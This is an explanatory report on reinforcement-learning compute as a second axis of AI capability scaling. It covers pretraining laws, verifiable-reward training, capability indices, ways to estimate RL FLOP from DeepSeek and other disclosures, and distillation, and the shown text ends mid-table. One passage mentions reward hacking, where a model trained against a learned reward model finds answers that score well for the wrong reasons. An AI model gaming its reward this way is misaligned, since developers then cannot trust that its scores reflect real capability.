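# Reinforcement-learning compute as a second axis of AI capability scaling, and whether outsiders can measure it

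## Pretraining, reinforcement learning and the compute-to-capability curve

A compute-to-capability curve is a fitted function that predicts an AI model's test scores from the amount of computation its developer used to train it. The people who most need such curves tend to work outside the laboratory that built the model. An analyst at a competing firm or in a government office may know how much pretraining computation a developer declared for its last few language models, and can look up those models' scores on public tests. The analyst would like to use these figures to predict the next model's scores before it comes out.

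For several years, the compute used to pretrain a model was enough to roughly estimate its capability. That figure has been much less useful since late 2024, because developers now add a second compute-intensive training stage, reinforcement learning, and rarely publish how much compute it uses.

### Pretraining and its scaling laws

Analysts count training computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the developer adjusts them so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a huge body of text. The loss measures the model's error. It is the average, over all tokens, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave that token a probability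 of one in four, the loss on it is about 1.39; at one in two, the loss is about 0.69. Pretraining produces the base model.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out the rule of thumb for the cost. Running one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again. That makes six, so for a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

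C ≈ 6 × N × D

DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which implies about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute. Outsiders can easily calculate this from those two figures alone, which technical reports used to publish routinely.

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, for how the loss falls as the inputs grow. Kaplan and colleagues found power laws that held over several orders of magnitude. With compute spent in the best way, the loss fell as compute to the power −0.050, so a tenfold increase multiplied the loss by 0.89. They also concluded that most of any extra budget should go into a larger model and little of it into more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, disagreed on that point after training over 400 models. They fitted

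L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is not fully predictable, the second term is the penalty for a model of limited size and the third the penalty for limited training data. On their estimates size and data should grow at about the same rate. Chinchilla was their test of this. It had the same compute budget as the earlier model Gopher, a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text, and it did better across a wide range of tests. A replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), reconstructed part of the data and disputed the confidence intervals on the fitted constants. Even with hundreds of controlled runs, then, the precision of such a curve was open to argument.

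These laws explain why a single compute figure was once worth having. When a developer splits its budget between size and data in roughly the recommended proportion, the budget fixes both, and with them the loss. Test scores follow the loss with some slack. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, showed how far this goes for somebody who trains nothing and only looks at released models. They collected the test scores of 77 base models from 21 families, a family being a set of models that one developer trained by one method at several sizes. One underlying factor accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores. Within a family that factor rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, with an R² above 0.9 (an R² of 1 would be a perfect fit):

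capability ≈ θ × log(C) + ν

A sigmoid, an S-shaped function that flattens out at 0% and 100%, then converts capability into a score on a particular test. The constants θ and ν differ between model families because some developers get more capability out of each FLOP than others. For example, Gopher and Chinchilla used equal compute but got different scores.

So the analyst could take a rival's earlier models, estimate θ and ν, and put in the new compute budget. The method was rough because model families often contain only three to five models, and a change in how the developer trains shifts the constants. Ruan and colleagues also limited this part of their analysis to base models to avoid the complications that later training introduces.

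### Reinforcement learning on one maths problem

The most important later training for this report is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A verifiable reward is a score that a program can assign, for example by checking whether a final answer is correct or whether code passes its tests.

Take a competition problem whose answer is 204, and the settings in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models. The model writes 16 complete attempts at the problem. Each attempt is a rollout. Because there is some randomness in how the model picks its tokens, the rollouts differ. A program finds the final answer in each, in a box or some other agreed place, and compares it with 204. Suppose four are right. Those four get a reward of 1 and the other twelve get 0. (DeepSeek also gave a reward for keeping to the required layout, which the example leaves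 out.) The algorithm then scores each rollout against the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the four correct rollouts slightly more probable and the tokens in the other twelve slightly less. To keep any single update from damaging the model, the algorithm limits the size of the change and penalizes drift from an earlier copy of the model. Each training step covers 32 problems this way, and the next step starts from the updated model.

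The reward carries very little information. A lucky guess after a page of muddled reasoning gets the same reward of 1 as a sound derivation. Training favors sound reasoning only over many problems, because it succeeds more often. If all sixteen rollouts fail, or all succeed, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem in that round. The model has to solve a problem at least occasionally to learn from it, which suggests that the quality of the base model will matter.

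Supervised fine-tuning, the other common way to train a base model further, trains the model to reproduce written answers token by token. Another model often produces these answers. Each one carries much more information than a reward of 1 or 0, but a person or a model has to write it. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, describes this as a choice between weak but scalable feedback and richer labels, and says it is not yet known when the weak feedback is sufficient. DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning for R1-Zero, an experimental version of its model, on the hypothesis that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model tries. It used both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train the finished R1.

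Developers were already using reinforcement learning to train language models before 2024. In the earlier form, people compared pairs of answers, and the developer trained a second network (the reward model) to predict which answer they would prefer, then trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented training method, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". Its developers kept the older objective but replaced the reward model with a function that checked each answer and gave a reward of 10 if it was correct and 0 otherwise. Results got worse when they added the reward model's scores to the verified rewards.

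For compute, the main difference between the two kinds of reward is how long a developer can keep training with them. A reward model only approximates what people like, and in a long training run the language model tends to find answers that score well for the wrong reasons, a failure known as reward hacking. DeepSeek kept learned reward models out of its reasoning training for this reason. In R1's second round of reinforcement learning, it used preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. An answer key is harder to exploit, but it exists only for tasks with checkable answers.

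### The o1 announcement

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (12 September 2024) brought the idea of a second axis to public notice. It announced o1, a reasoning model, meaning one that reinforcement learning has taught to write out long reasoning before it answers. Two charts plotted accuracy on the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, against compute on a logarithmic scale. One chart varied RL compute, the computation used for reinforcement learning, including generating rollouts. The other varied inference compute, which the finished model uses to answer and which grows with the length of its reasoning. Accuracy rose smoothly in both, and analysts have since tried to estimate slopes from them. OpenAI wrote that the constraints on scaling this approach "differ substantially from those of LLM pretraining" and that it was still investigating them.

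The gains were large but very uneven. With one attempt per problem (pass@1), o1 solved 74.4% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, o1 scored 90.8% and GPT-4o scored 88.0%.

DeepSeek published its method a few months later. R1-Zero's score on the same competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during a reinforcement-learning run that used much less compute than its pretraining. When OpenAI announced o3, it showed a chart in which the model had ten times the training compute of o1. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, thinks this figure almost certainly refers to reinforcement learning alone.

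In a separate analysis of early reasoning models, Epoch AI estimated how far o1 departed from the old curve. It fitted a sigmoid from pretraining compute to benchmark score for OpenAI's GPT series, then found the pretraining compute at which the curve would have reached o1's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. That was roughly nine times GPT-4o's pretraining compute. The extra training that turned GPT-4o into o1 most likely used less than 20% of GPT-4o's compute, so an analyst working from total training compute would have expected o1 to be barely better than GPT-4o.

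The factor of nine is uncertain. Epoch AI had to assume that o1 was developed from GPT-4o, the estimates varied widely between benchmarks, and part of the gain comes from longer thinking when the model answers, not from training. These uncertainties are too small to close the gap between nine and 1.2, so the single-number forecast still fails.

### The curve in one dimension and in two

In its simplest form the older curve has one input. If K is a model's capability on some linear scale and C_pre its pretraining compute, then

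K ≈ a + b × log₁₀(C_pre)

The coefficient b is the slope per tenfold: the points of capability gained each time pretraining compute goes up by a factor of ten. The natural extension adds a second term for RL compute:

K ≈ a + b × log₁₀(C_pre) + c × log₁₀(C_RL)

There are now two slopes, b for pretraining compute and c for RL compute. A developer that triples its pretraining compute gains about 0.48 × b, because the base-10 logarithm of three is about 0.48. If it also raises RL compute tenfold, as OpenAI apparently did between o1 and o3, it gains a further c. The analyst in the opening example can predict the first gain but has to guess the second.

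This form is convenient but almost certainly too simple. It assumes that ten times more reinforcement learning compute raises the score by the same amount for a weak base model as for a strong one. Adding a product term, d × log₁₀(C_pre) × log₁₀(C_RL), would let the effect depend on the base model, but it would also add another constant to estimate from few data points. The form also breaks down for a model with no reinforcement learning, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Finally, it has no upper limit, whereas *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) found that, for a fixed model and fixed training data, the score on held-out problems climbs from its initial level and then levels off towards a ceiling. A straight line in log C_RL can describe the middle of that climb fairly well. The paper noted that reinforcement learning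 had until then lacked predictive methods comparable to those for pretraining. Its curve shows how the score changes with C_RL at a single value of C_pre.

Inference compute is in effect a third input. The same reasoning model scores differently when it is allowed to think for longer, so its scores must be reported with the thinking setting used. Fitting one curve to scores from different settings will misattribute gains from longer thinking to training.

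### Capability as a measured quantity

All this requires a number for K. One option is a score on a single benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. Such a score is easy to understand but works only over a narrow range, because weak models score near zero and strong ones near 100%, whatever their exact ability. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, which is too short a period to fit a curve across several generations of models. The result also depends on the benchmark chosen, since o1 was a large advance on the AIME but a modest one on MMLU.

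The main alternative is an index. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper that Google DeepMind financed and co-wrote, describe the method behind it. Every model gets a capability and every benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and the expected score is

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

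where σ is the sigmoid. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The fitting procedure looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all known scores at once, in the paper 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models need not have taken the same tests, provided that enough other models link those tests together. In the index's published data, for instance, GPT-5 mini at its medium thinking setting has an ECI of about 142. It scored 78% on a mock AIME and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set of mathematics problems, and one capability value has to account for both results.

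The index calculation uses neither compute nor release date. If the index already contained an assumption about compute, analysts could not use it to test how capability depends on compute.

The ECI's zero point and unit are arbitrary; Epoch AI set them by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. A slope in ECI points per tenfold increase in compute is therefore meaningful only when compared with another slope or with the gap between two familiar models. When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of tasks a model could complete, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR. Scores can shift slightly when new results come in, because Epoch refits the whole index. A model needs results from at least four benchmarks to get a score.

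On the paper's scale, which uses different units from the published index, GPT-4o scores 1.77 and o1 at its high setting scores 2.28. That gap of 0.51 is close to the frontier's average annual gain of 0.55. GPT-4.5 probably had more training compute than o1 but scores lower, at 2.09. A single compute figure therefore fails to predict capability both on a broad index and on the mathematics tests where reinforcement learning works best.

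The index hides variation across benchmarks that a two-dimensional fit needs. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number fully captures what a model can do, and they found systematic errors: Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that asks where a photograph was taken. Pretraining tends to raise most scores together. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards raises some far more than others, and Epoch AI's comparison of reasoning models with their predecessors found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks it examined. An index with many mathematics and coding tests will therefore show a steeper slope for RL compute than one with few, even for the same models. This kind of training also has drawbacks that hardly any capability benchmark measures. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with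 Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists poorer calibration and a reduced tendency to abstain from answering among them, and argues that gains in reasoning should be considered provisional until evaluators have controlled for such effects.

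## How reinforcement-learning compute is counted

Plotting the curve requires a value for C_RL as well as a score for each model, and the published values are hard to reconcile. Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek's R1 used about 20% as much compute as pretraining its base model. Khatri and colleagues give 3.75% for R1-Zero, a closely related model. To judge which figure is more accurate, an analyst needs a formula for the compute used in a run and rules for what to include in the total.

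### From tokens to FLOP

In reinforcement learning the model has to write its own training text. Writing one token takes a forward pass, about 2N FLOP for a model with N parameters, and learning from it takes the same 6N as in pretraining. If the developer trains on every generated token exactly once, a run that generates T tokens costs

C_RL ≈ 2NT + 6NT = 8NT

Here N counts only the active parameters, the ones the model uses on any one token. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a small part of its network. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so using the total in the formula would overstate the compute by a factor of 18. The formula also leaves out the compute used to relate each token to all the earlier ones, so its result is somewhat low for very long rollouts.

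Most runs do not match the simple case exactly. A fuller version is

C_RL ≈ 2N × T_gen + 6N × T_train + 2N × T_ref + 2R × T_score

The model generates T_gen tokens, and the developer trains it on T_train of them, counting repeats. A reference model processes T_ref tokens, and a reward model with R parameters processes T_score tokens.

T_train is smaller than T_gen when the developer discards rollouts. For example, the recipe of Khatri and colleagues drops a group from the update if all its rollouts earned the same reward. Each token in such a group takes 2N FLOP instead of 8N. An analyst who counts only the tokens that reach the update will miss this compute.

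R1-Zero's training penalizes the model for drifting from a reference model, an earlier copy of itself. Measuring that drift takes another forward pass over every rollout, which raises training compute from 8N to about 10N per token. Khatri and colleagues use no drift penalty, so they skip this pass.

The computation needed for scoring depends on the kind of reward. Comparing a final answer with an answer key takes almost none. Running code against tests can be slow, but it does not require a model. A learned reward model has to process the whole rollout. DeepSeek gave its reward model for helpfulness the same architecture as R1, so scoring a token with it takes about as much computation as generating one. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, also trains a second network, about the same size as the model, to predict the reward. DeepSeek's own algorithm avoids that extra computation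 by comparing rollouts within a group, as *DeepSeek-R1* explains.

In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems within fixed compute budgets and varied the shares spent on generating, updating and scoring. For a 3-billion-parameter model with rule-based rewards, the runs with the highest reward spent about 72% of their compute on updates, close to the three quarters that the 8N rule implies. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model grading the reasoning, the share was about 44%. The reward model takes up part of the budget because it reads every token the smaller model writes, which more than triples the compute per token, so Wilhelm and Kao do not conclude that such a reward calls for less learning. Two runs with the same total compute can therefore contain different amounts of learning, and Wilhelm and Kao recommend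 that developers publish the breakdown. Their experiments cover one model family with few repeat runs, and their updates adjusted only a small set of added parameters, so the exact shares may not carry over to large runs.

### Counting tokens or counting hours

An outsider can estimate the cost of a run from the tokens or from the hardware time. Epoch AI used tokens for Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters. The run had 90 steps, each with 64 problems and 8 rollouts per problem. Epoch AI assumed that a rollout averaged 10,000 tokens:

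90 × 64 × 8 × 10,000 ≈ 460 million tokens

This comes to about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP at 6N per token, the rule Epoch AI applied, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ at 8N. Both figures are less than 0.01% of the model's pretraining compute. The assumed rollout length is the least certain input, because Epoch AI took it from the middle of a graph and could not tell whether it was the true average. But the run would still be tiny if the rollouts were several times longer.

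For Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, a model with 253 billion parameters, Epoch AI started from hardware time:

FLOP = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP per second × utilization

Utilization is the fraction of the chip's peak speed that the run achieves. Nvidia reported 140,000 hours on H100 chips, each of which can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI assumed 30% utilization:

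140,000 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.30 ≈ 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP

Nvidia developed the model from Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the reinforcement learning added about 0.4%.

### Why GPU-hours convert badly

A utilization of 30% is ordinary for pretraining but probably too high for reinforcement learning, as Epoch AI acknowledged it might be. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* uses 15–35% for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning but only 5–20% for reinforcement learning. At 5–20%, Nvidia's 140,000 hours come to between 2.5 × 10²² and 1 × 10²³ FLOP, a fourfold range that lies entirely below the first estimate.

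Utilization drops in rollouts because the model has to generate tokens one at a time, each depending on the ones before it. In pretraining the whole text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of its tokens in parallel. For every new token in a rollout, the chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory, and it does little arithmetic with them before the next fetch. Generating many rollouts in parallel helps, but they differ in length, and chips can sit idle while the longest ones finish. DeepSeek had its model predict several tokens ahead to shorten that wait. It also scheduled slow code tests to overlap with other stages.

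When compute is counted in GPU-hours, a change in scheduling can look like a change in learning. Khatri and colleagues put generation and training on separate groups of GPUs and compared two schedules. In the older one, the generators write a full batch, and the trainers work through it in several updates. In the newer one, the generators keep writing and receive each new version of the model as soon as it is ready. Both schedules led to about the same performance ceiling, but the newer one got there in fewer GPU-hours, which Khatri and colleagues attribute to less idle time. At least part of that advantage would disappear if compute were counted in FLOP, since an idle chip uses up GPU-hours without doing any arithmetic.

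Chip type and arithmetic precision also complicate estimates based on GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues used Nvidia's GB200, a newer and faster chip than DeepSeek's H800s, so their longest run, at 100,000 GPU-hours, involved much more computation than the same number of hours on H800s. Nvidia generated rollouts for Llama-Nemotron Ultra in 8-bit arithmetic and did the updates in 16-bit. An H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit, so no single peak speed applies to the whole run. For its database of AI models, Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information, because estimates from hardware usually need more assumptions.

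### The DeepSeek figures

R1-Zero allows a check of one method against the other, because DeepSeek eventually published both its GPU-hours and its training settings. Epoch AI's estimate for R1 came earlier. It rested on a guess that the reinforcement learning had generated about 2 trillion tokens, and the 8N rule reproduces it:

8 × 37 billion × 2 trillion ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model with R1, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The 20% figure is R1's reinforcement-learning compute divided by that estimate.

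DeepSeek published the GPU-hours for R1 with the peer-reviewed version of its paper in *Nature*. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the supplementary material disclosed the cost of training R1 for the first time, as $294,000 on top of about $6 million for the base model. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the $294,000 to 101,000 H800-hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating fine-tuning data and 41,000 for R1 itself, at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour.

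The 3.75% figure is almost certainly a ratio of GPU-hours, although Khatri and colleagues describe it as a share of compute. If 100,000 hours are 3.75% of pretraining, pretraining took about 2.67 million hours, which is close to the 2.788 million H800-hours that the programmer Simon Willison reported for all of V3's training.

DeepSeek's settings make it possible to calculate the FLOP directly. R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 rollouts in each. DeepSeek limited a rollout to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and to 65,536 after that. If every rollout had reached the limit, the total would have been

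512 × (8,200 × 32,768 + 2,200 × 65,536) ≈ 0.21 trillion tokens

DeepSeek trained on each rollout once, so the 8N rule gives at most 6 × 10²² FLOP. That is a tenth of Epoch AI's figure and about 2% of pretraining compute. Adding the reference model's pass raises the maximum to about 8 × 10²² FLOP. The true value must be lower, because many rollouts ended well before the limit.

An estimate from GPU-hours gives a similar result. An H800 has a 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so 101,000 GPU-hours at 5–20% utilization come to between 2 × 10²² and 7 × 10²² FLOP.

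| Model | Basis | RL compute (FLOP) | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 460 million tokens, length assumed | 4–5 × 10¹⁹ | under 0.01% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 140,000 H100-hours at 30% | 1.5 × 10²³ | about 0.4% |
| R1, Epoch AI's estimate | 2 trillion tokens, a guess | 6 × 10²³ | about 20% |
| R1-Zero, from its settings | at most 0.21 trillion tokens, at 8N | at most 6 × 10²² | at most 2% |
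| R1-Zero, from its hours | 101,000 H800-hours at 5–20% | 2–7 × 10²² | 0.6–2.4% |

The gap exists mainly because Epoch AI's guess about tokens was too high, probably by a factor of ten or more. The difference between the two models explains little, because R1's own reinforcement learning took fewer than half as many hours as R1-Zero's. Even if the chips had run at full 16-bit speed for all 147,000 hours in DeepSeek's table, they would have performed only 5 × 10²³ FLOP.

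The difference in units, by contrast, makes the gap between the two published percentages look smaller than it is. Epoch AI calculated that V3's pretraining ran at around 23% of the H800's 8-bit peak. R1-Zero's training reached at most 14% of the same peak. An hour of reinforcement learning therefore involved less arithmetic than an hour of pretraining, so R1-Zero's training was a larger share of pretraining in hours than in FLOP. Converting everything to FLOP widens the gap from about five times to eight times or more.

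Epoch AI described the estimate as very uncertain, and DeepSeek was then the most open of the leading developers. The error gives a fair idea of how far off an informed estimate can be when a developer publishes its method but not the amount of training.

### What belongs in the total

The formula gives the compute used in one run, but a finished model usually depends on several. Epoch AI notes that reasoning training typically combines supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in multiple stages. To make R1, for example, DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero and turned its cleaned-up rollouts into a few thousand starting examples. It fine-tuned the base model on these and ran a first round of reinforcement learning. It then had the resulting model attempt a large set of problems, kept about 600,000 correct solutions and added 200,000 examples of other kinds. Finally, it fine-tuned the base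 model on all 800,000 and ran a second round of reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek went back to the original base model for the second fine-tuning, so the finished R1 directly received only the second round of reinforcement learning. That round ran for 1,700 steps and used at most about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP if the batch size and length limit stayed the same. The earlier reinforcement learning influenced R1 through training examples. Counting only the updates to R1's own parameters would therefore leave out most of the reinforcement learning that made it good at mathematics.

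A more useful rule is to include any reinforcement-learning run on the same base model whose outputs went into the final model. R1's total then covers R1-Zero and both of R1's own rounds, which raises it from 41,000 to 142,000 GPU-hours. The increase is a factor of about 3.5, or roughly half of a tenfold step on the logarithmic axis. Such a choice does little harm if an analyst applies it to every model. Multiplying all the C_RL values by the same factor shifts the curve sideways but doesn't change its slope per tenfold increase in compute. If the analyst counts one developer's compute narrowly and another's broadly, the slope will be wrong.

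Supervised fine-tuning compute should be counted separately from reinforcement-learning compute. Fine-tuning takes 6N FLOP per token for each pass through the data, which comes to 2–3 × 10²¹ FLOP for R1's 800,000 examples, averaging 5,355 tokens each. This is small next to the upper limit for R1-Zero, but written solutions give richer feedback than rewards, so there is no reason to expect a FLOP of fine-tuning to have the same effect as a FLOP of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's database already records fine-tuning compute separately from the training total, which includes the pretraining of any base model.

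C_RL should exclude failed runs and experiments. They affect the finished model only through what the developer learned from them, and in a fitted curve that benefit appears as a better recipe. But they can be expensive, and a budget for building a reasoning model from scratch would have to include them. Epoch AI found that, across all kinds of training, final runs account for a minority of what developers spend on research compute. DeepSeek's cost table leaves out its preliminary trials on A100 chips with a 30-billion-parameter model. The company also describes reinforcement learning on two smaller models that brought no meaningful improvement on the AIME, and abandoned attempts at step-by-step grading and tree search. When a developer announces a single compute figure, outsiders may not know whether it includes failed runs and experiments. Epoch AI points out that nobody outside OpenAI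 knows how the company measured the tenfold compute increase from o1 to o3.

The outputs of reinforcement learning can also end up in the next model's pretraining data. Training on these tokens takes 6N FLOPs per token, as with any others, and the compute used to generate them is counted toward the earlier model. Their effect on capability is harder to attribute. A base model that has trained on many worked solutions starts out better at reasoning, and this gain appears in the fitted curve as an effect of pretraining compute. DeepSeek says that it pretrained V3's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books without deliberately adding synthetic text, but that some of the pages contained large numbers of answers written by OpenAI models. In V3's later training, DeepSeek distilled reasoning ability from its R1 series into the model, according to V3 documentation quoted by Willison.

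DeepSeek tested whether reinforcement learning depends on the base model having already seen reasoning traces from models like o1. It trained Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, before o1 and therefore before any such traces had been published. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version its developer had tuned to follow instructions. Reinforcement learning evidently works without those traces, but the test does not measure how much of a newer base model's ability comes from another developer's reinforcement learning.

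### Training on another model's reasoning

Distillation, in which a developer fine-tunes one model on answers written by a stronger one, causes the largest counting problem. Two DeepSeek experiments with Qwen2.5-32B, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter base model, show why. In one, DeepSeek trained the model by reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps. If the batch size and length limit were the same as in R1-Zero's early training, 10,000 steps would take at most about 4 × 10²² FLOP. In the other, DeepSeek used no reinforcement learning and fine-tuned the model on the 800,000 examples from R1's training. This took two or three passes and used about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP.

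The distilled model solved 72.6% of the 2024 AIME problems in one attempt, compared with 47.0% for the model trained with reinforcement learning. It also did better on every other benchmark DeepSeek reported for both. A curve fitted to these two models alone would imply that reinforcement learning makes a model worse, because the distilled model had none. Distillation also works for very small models. DeepSeek's distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9% on AIME, about three times GPT-4o's result, after roughly 10²⁰ FLOP of fine-tuning.

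The reinforcement learning had taken place in R1 and its predecessors. Adding the teacher's RL compute to the student's would count the same run again for every student, and DeepSeek released six. It would also leave out much of what the student gained, because R1's solutions reflect the pretraining of a much larger base model as well as the reinforcement learning. So it makes sense to add up earlier runs when they share the final model's base, and to treat data from a different and stronger base as a separate input.

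Phi-4-reasoning and Llama-Nemotron Ultra fall in between. Microsoft fine-tuned Phi-4-reasoning on traces from OpenAI's o3-mini before giving it a short reinforcement-learning run, and Nvidia trained Llama-Nemotron Ultra partly on data from R1. Llama-Nemotron Ultra scored comparably to R1 and o1. Epoch AI concludes that a reasoning model's benchmark results are a poor guide to how much reinforcement learning it received.

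For these models, the analyst should record the developer's own RL compute, however small, and mark the model as distilled. The analyst can then exclude distilled models from a fit or give them their own term. This is possible only if the developer discloses where its training examples came from. If it doesn't, a model that learned mostly from another model's answers may look unusually efficient at reinforcement learning.

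## What more reinforcement learning buys for one base model

The most direct way to measure what extra RL compute adds is to train one base model with one recipe and test it at intervals. A recipe is the algorithm, data and settings of a training run, but not the amount of compute. Khatri and colleagues ran many such experiments, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total, and fitted one formula to the results.

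### The sigmoid law

For a fixed model and fixed training data, their formula is

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the share of test problems the model solves in one attempt after C units of RL compute. R₀ is its score before RL starts. A is the ceiling, the score the run approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and B controls how steeply the score climbs around that point.

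The longest run, on a model with 8 billion parameters, had a fitted ceiling of 0.645, a C_mid of 10,909 GPU-hours and a B of 1.70. With these values, the formula gives 10% of the run's total gain by about 3,000 GPU-hours, half by 10,909 and 90% by about 40,000. Going from 10% to 90% takes 81^(1/B) times as much compute, or 13 times as much when B is 1.70 and more than 6,000 times as much when B is 0.5.

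On the two-input curve introduced earlier, each tenfold increase in RL compute brings the same gain, while on the sigmoid the gain depends on how much compute the run has already used. For this run, going from a tenth of C_mid to C_mid brings 48% of the total gain, the next tenfold increase brings another 48%, and the one after that brings 2%.

The curve is S-shaped partly because the model learns only from groups of rollouts in which some succeed and some fail. For N rollouts on a problem that the model solves with probability p, *CoScale-RL* (Chen, Gao and Wu, 2026) gives the chance of a mixed group as 1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N. With 16 rollouts, that is about 15% when p is 1%, almost 100% when p is 50%, and 15% again when p is 99%. Progress on a single problem should therefore be slow at first, fast in the middle and slow at the end. This doesn't explain where the ceiling for a whole test will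 lie, which depends heavily on the recipe.

### A forecast tested to 100,000 GPU-hours

Before the reinforcement learning, Khatri and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 32 billion tokens of reasoning traces, so R₀ already reflects some training in long reasoning. They then trained it on Polaris-53K, a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems with checkable answers, except for 1,000 chosen at random for testing. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted each test problem 16 times.

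They fitted the sigmoid to the scores between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, then continued training to 100,000. The later scores followed the extrapolated curve closely. They left out the first 1,500 hours because the formula doesn't describe the score's quick early rise well. The choice made little difference in this run. Fitting from the start to 50,000 hours gave the same ceiling, and fitting all 100,000 hours gave 0.655. In three repeats of a shorter run, the fitted ceiling varied by at most 0.015 in either direction, so Khatri and colleagues treat differences of less than 0.02 as noise. The method also worked on Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model from Meta, where they fitted the curve up to 16,000 hours and checked it up to 45,000.

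Predicting the second half of this run from the first half was relatively easy because the model had little left to gain. According to the fitted curve, it had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. Even if R₀ had been zero, the second half could have added only about three percentage points, and the score barely moved, as forecast.

A power law, the curve that pretraining studies usually fit, estimated this ceiling less reliably. For a score, it would be R(C) = A − D/C^B, with D a constant. When Khatri and colleagues fitted one to the same scores from 1,500 hours onward, it put the ceiling at 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every problem. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours lowered the estimate to 0.74. The power law found the right ceiling only when they fitted it to the late part of the run, for example between 30,000 and 60,000 hours. At high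 compute, the sigmoid and the power law are nearly the same function. They differ earlier in the run, where the sigmoid fit was much more stable.

The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. The model's scores on AIME, an outside benchmark, rose with RL compute too, but in runs with small batches, meaning fewer rollouts per update, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early while scores on the held-out problems kept rising. The curve can also differ between tasks within a run. When Khatri and colleagues trained one model on mathematics and code together, the fitted B was 2.05 for mathematics and 1.09 for code. An analyst who sees only public benchmark scores therefore can't assume that they will follow as regular a curve as the developer's scores on its own test problems.

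### What the recipe changes

The ceiling depended on choices that hardly affect how much compute training uses. One was the loss function, the formula that turns rewards into changes in the model's parameters. A common version called DAPO compares each token's probability under the current model with its probability when the model generated it. If the token has already become much more probable, DAPO stops it from contributing to a further increase. An alternative called CISPO limits how much weight such a token gets but still lets it contribute. Khatri and colleagues found a much higher ceiling with CISPO. They also found that as DAPO's cutoff increased, the ceiling rose up to a point and then fell.

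Another was numerical precision. The software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The loss function uses the ratio of these probabilities, so small rounding errors disturb training. Computing the model's last layer in 32-bit arithmetic in both raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

Larger batches and longer rollouts also raised the ceiling, at the cost of a slower start:

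| Run on the 8-billion-parameter model | Ceiling (A) | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch of 768, rollouts up to 14,000 tokens | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Batch of 512 | 0.605 | 2,818 | 1.77 |
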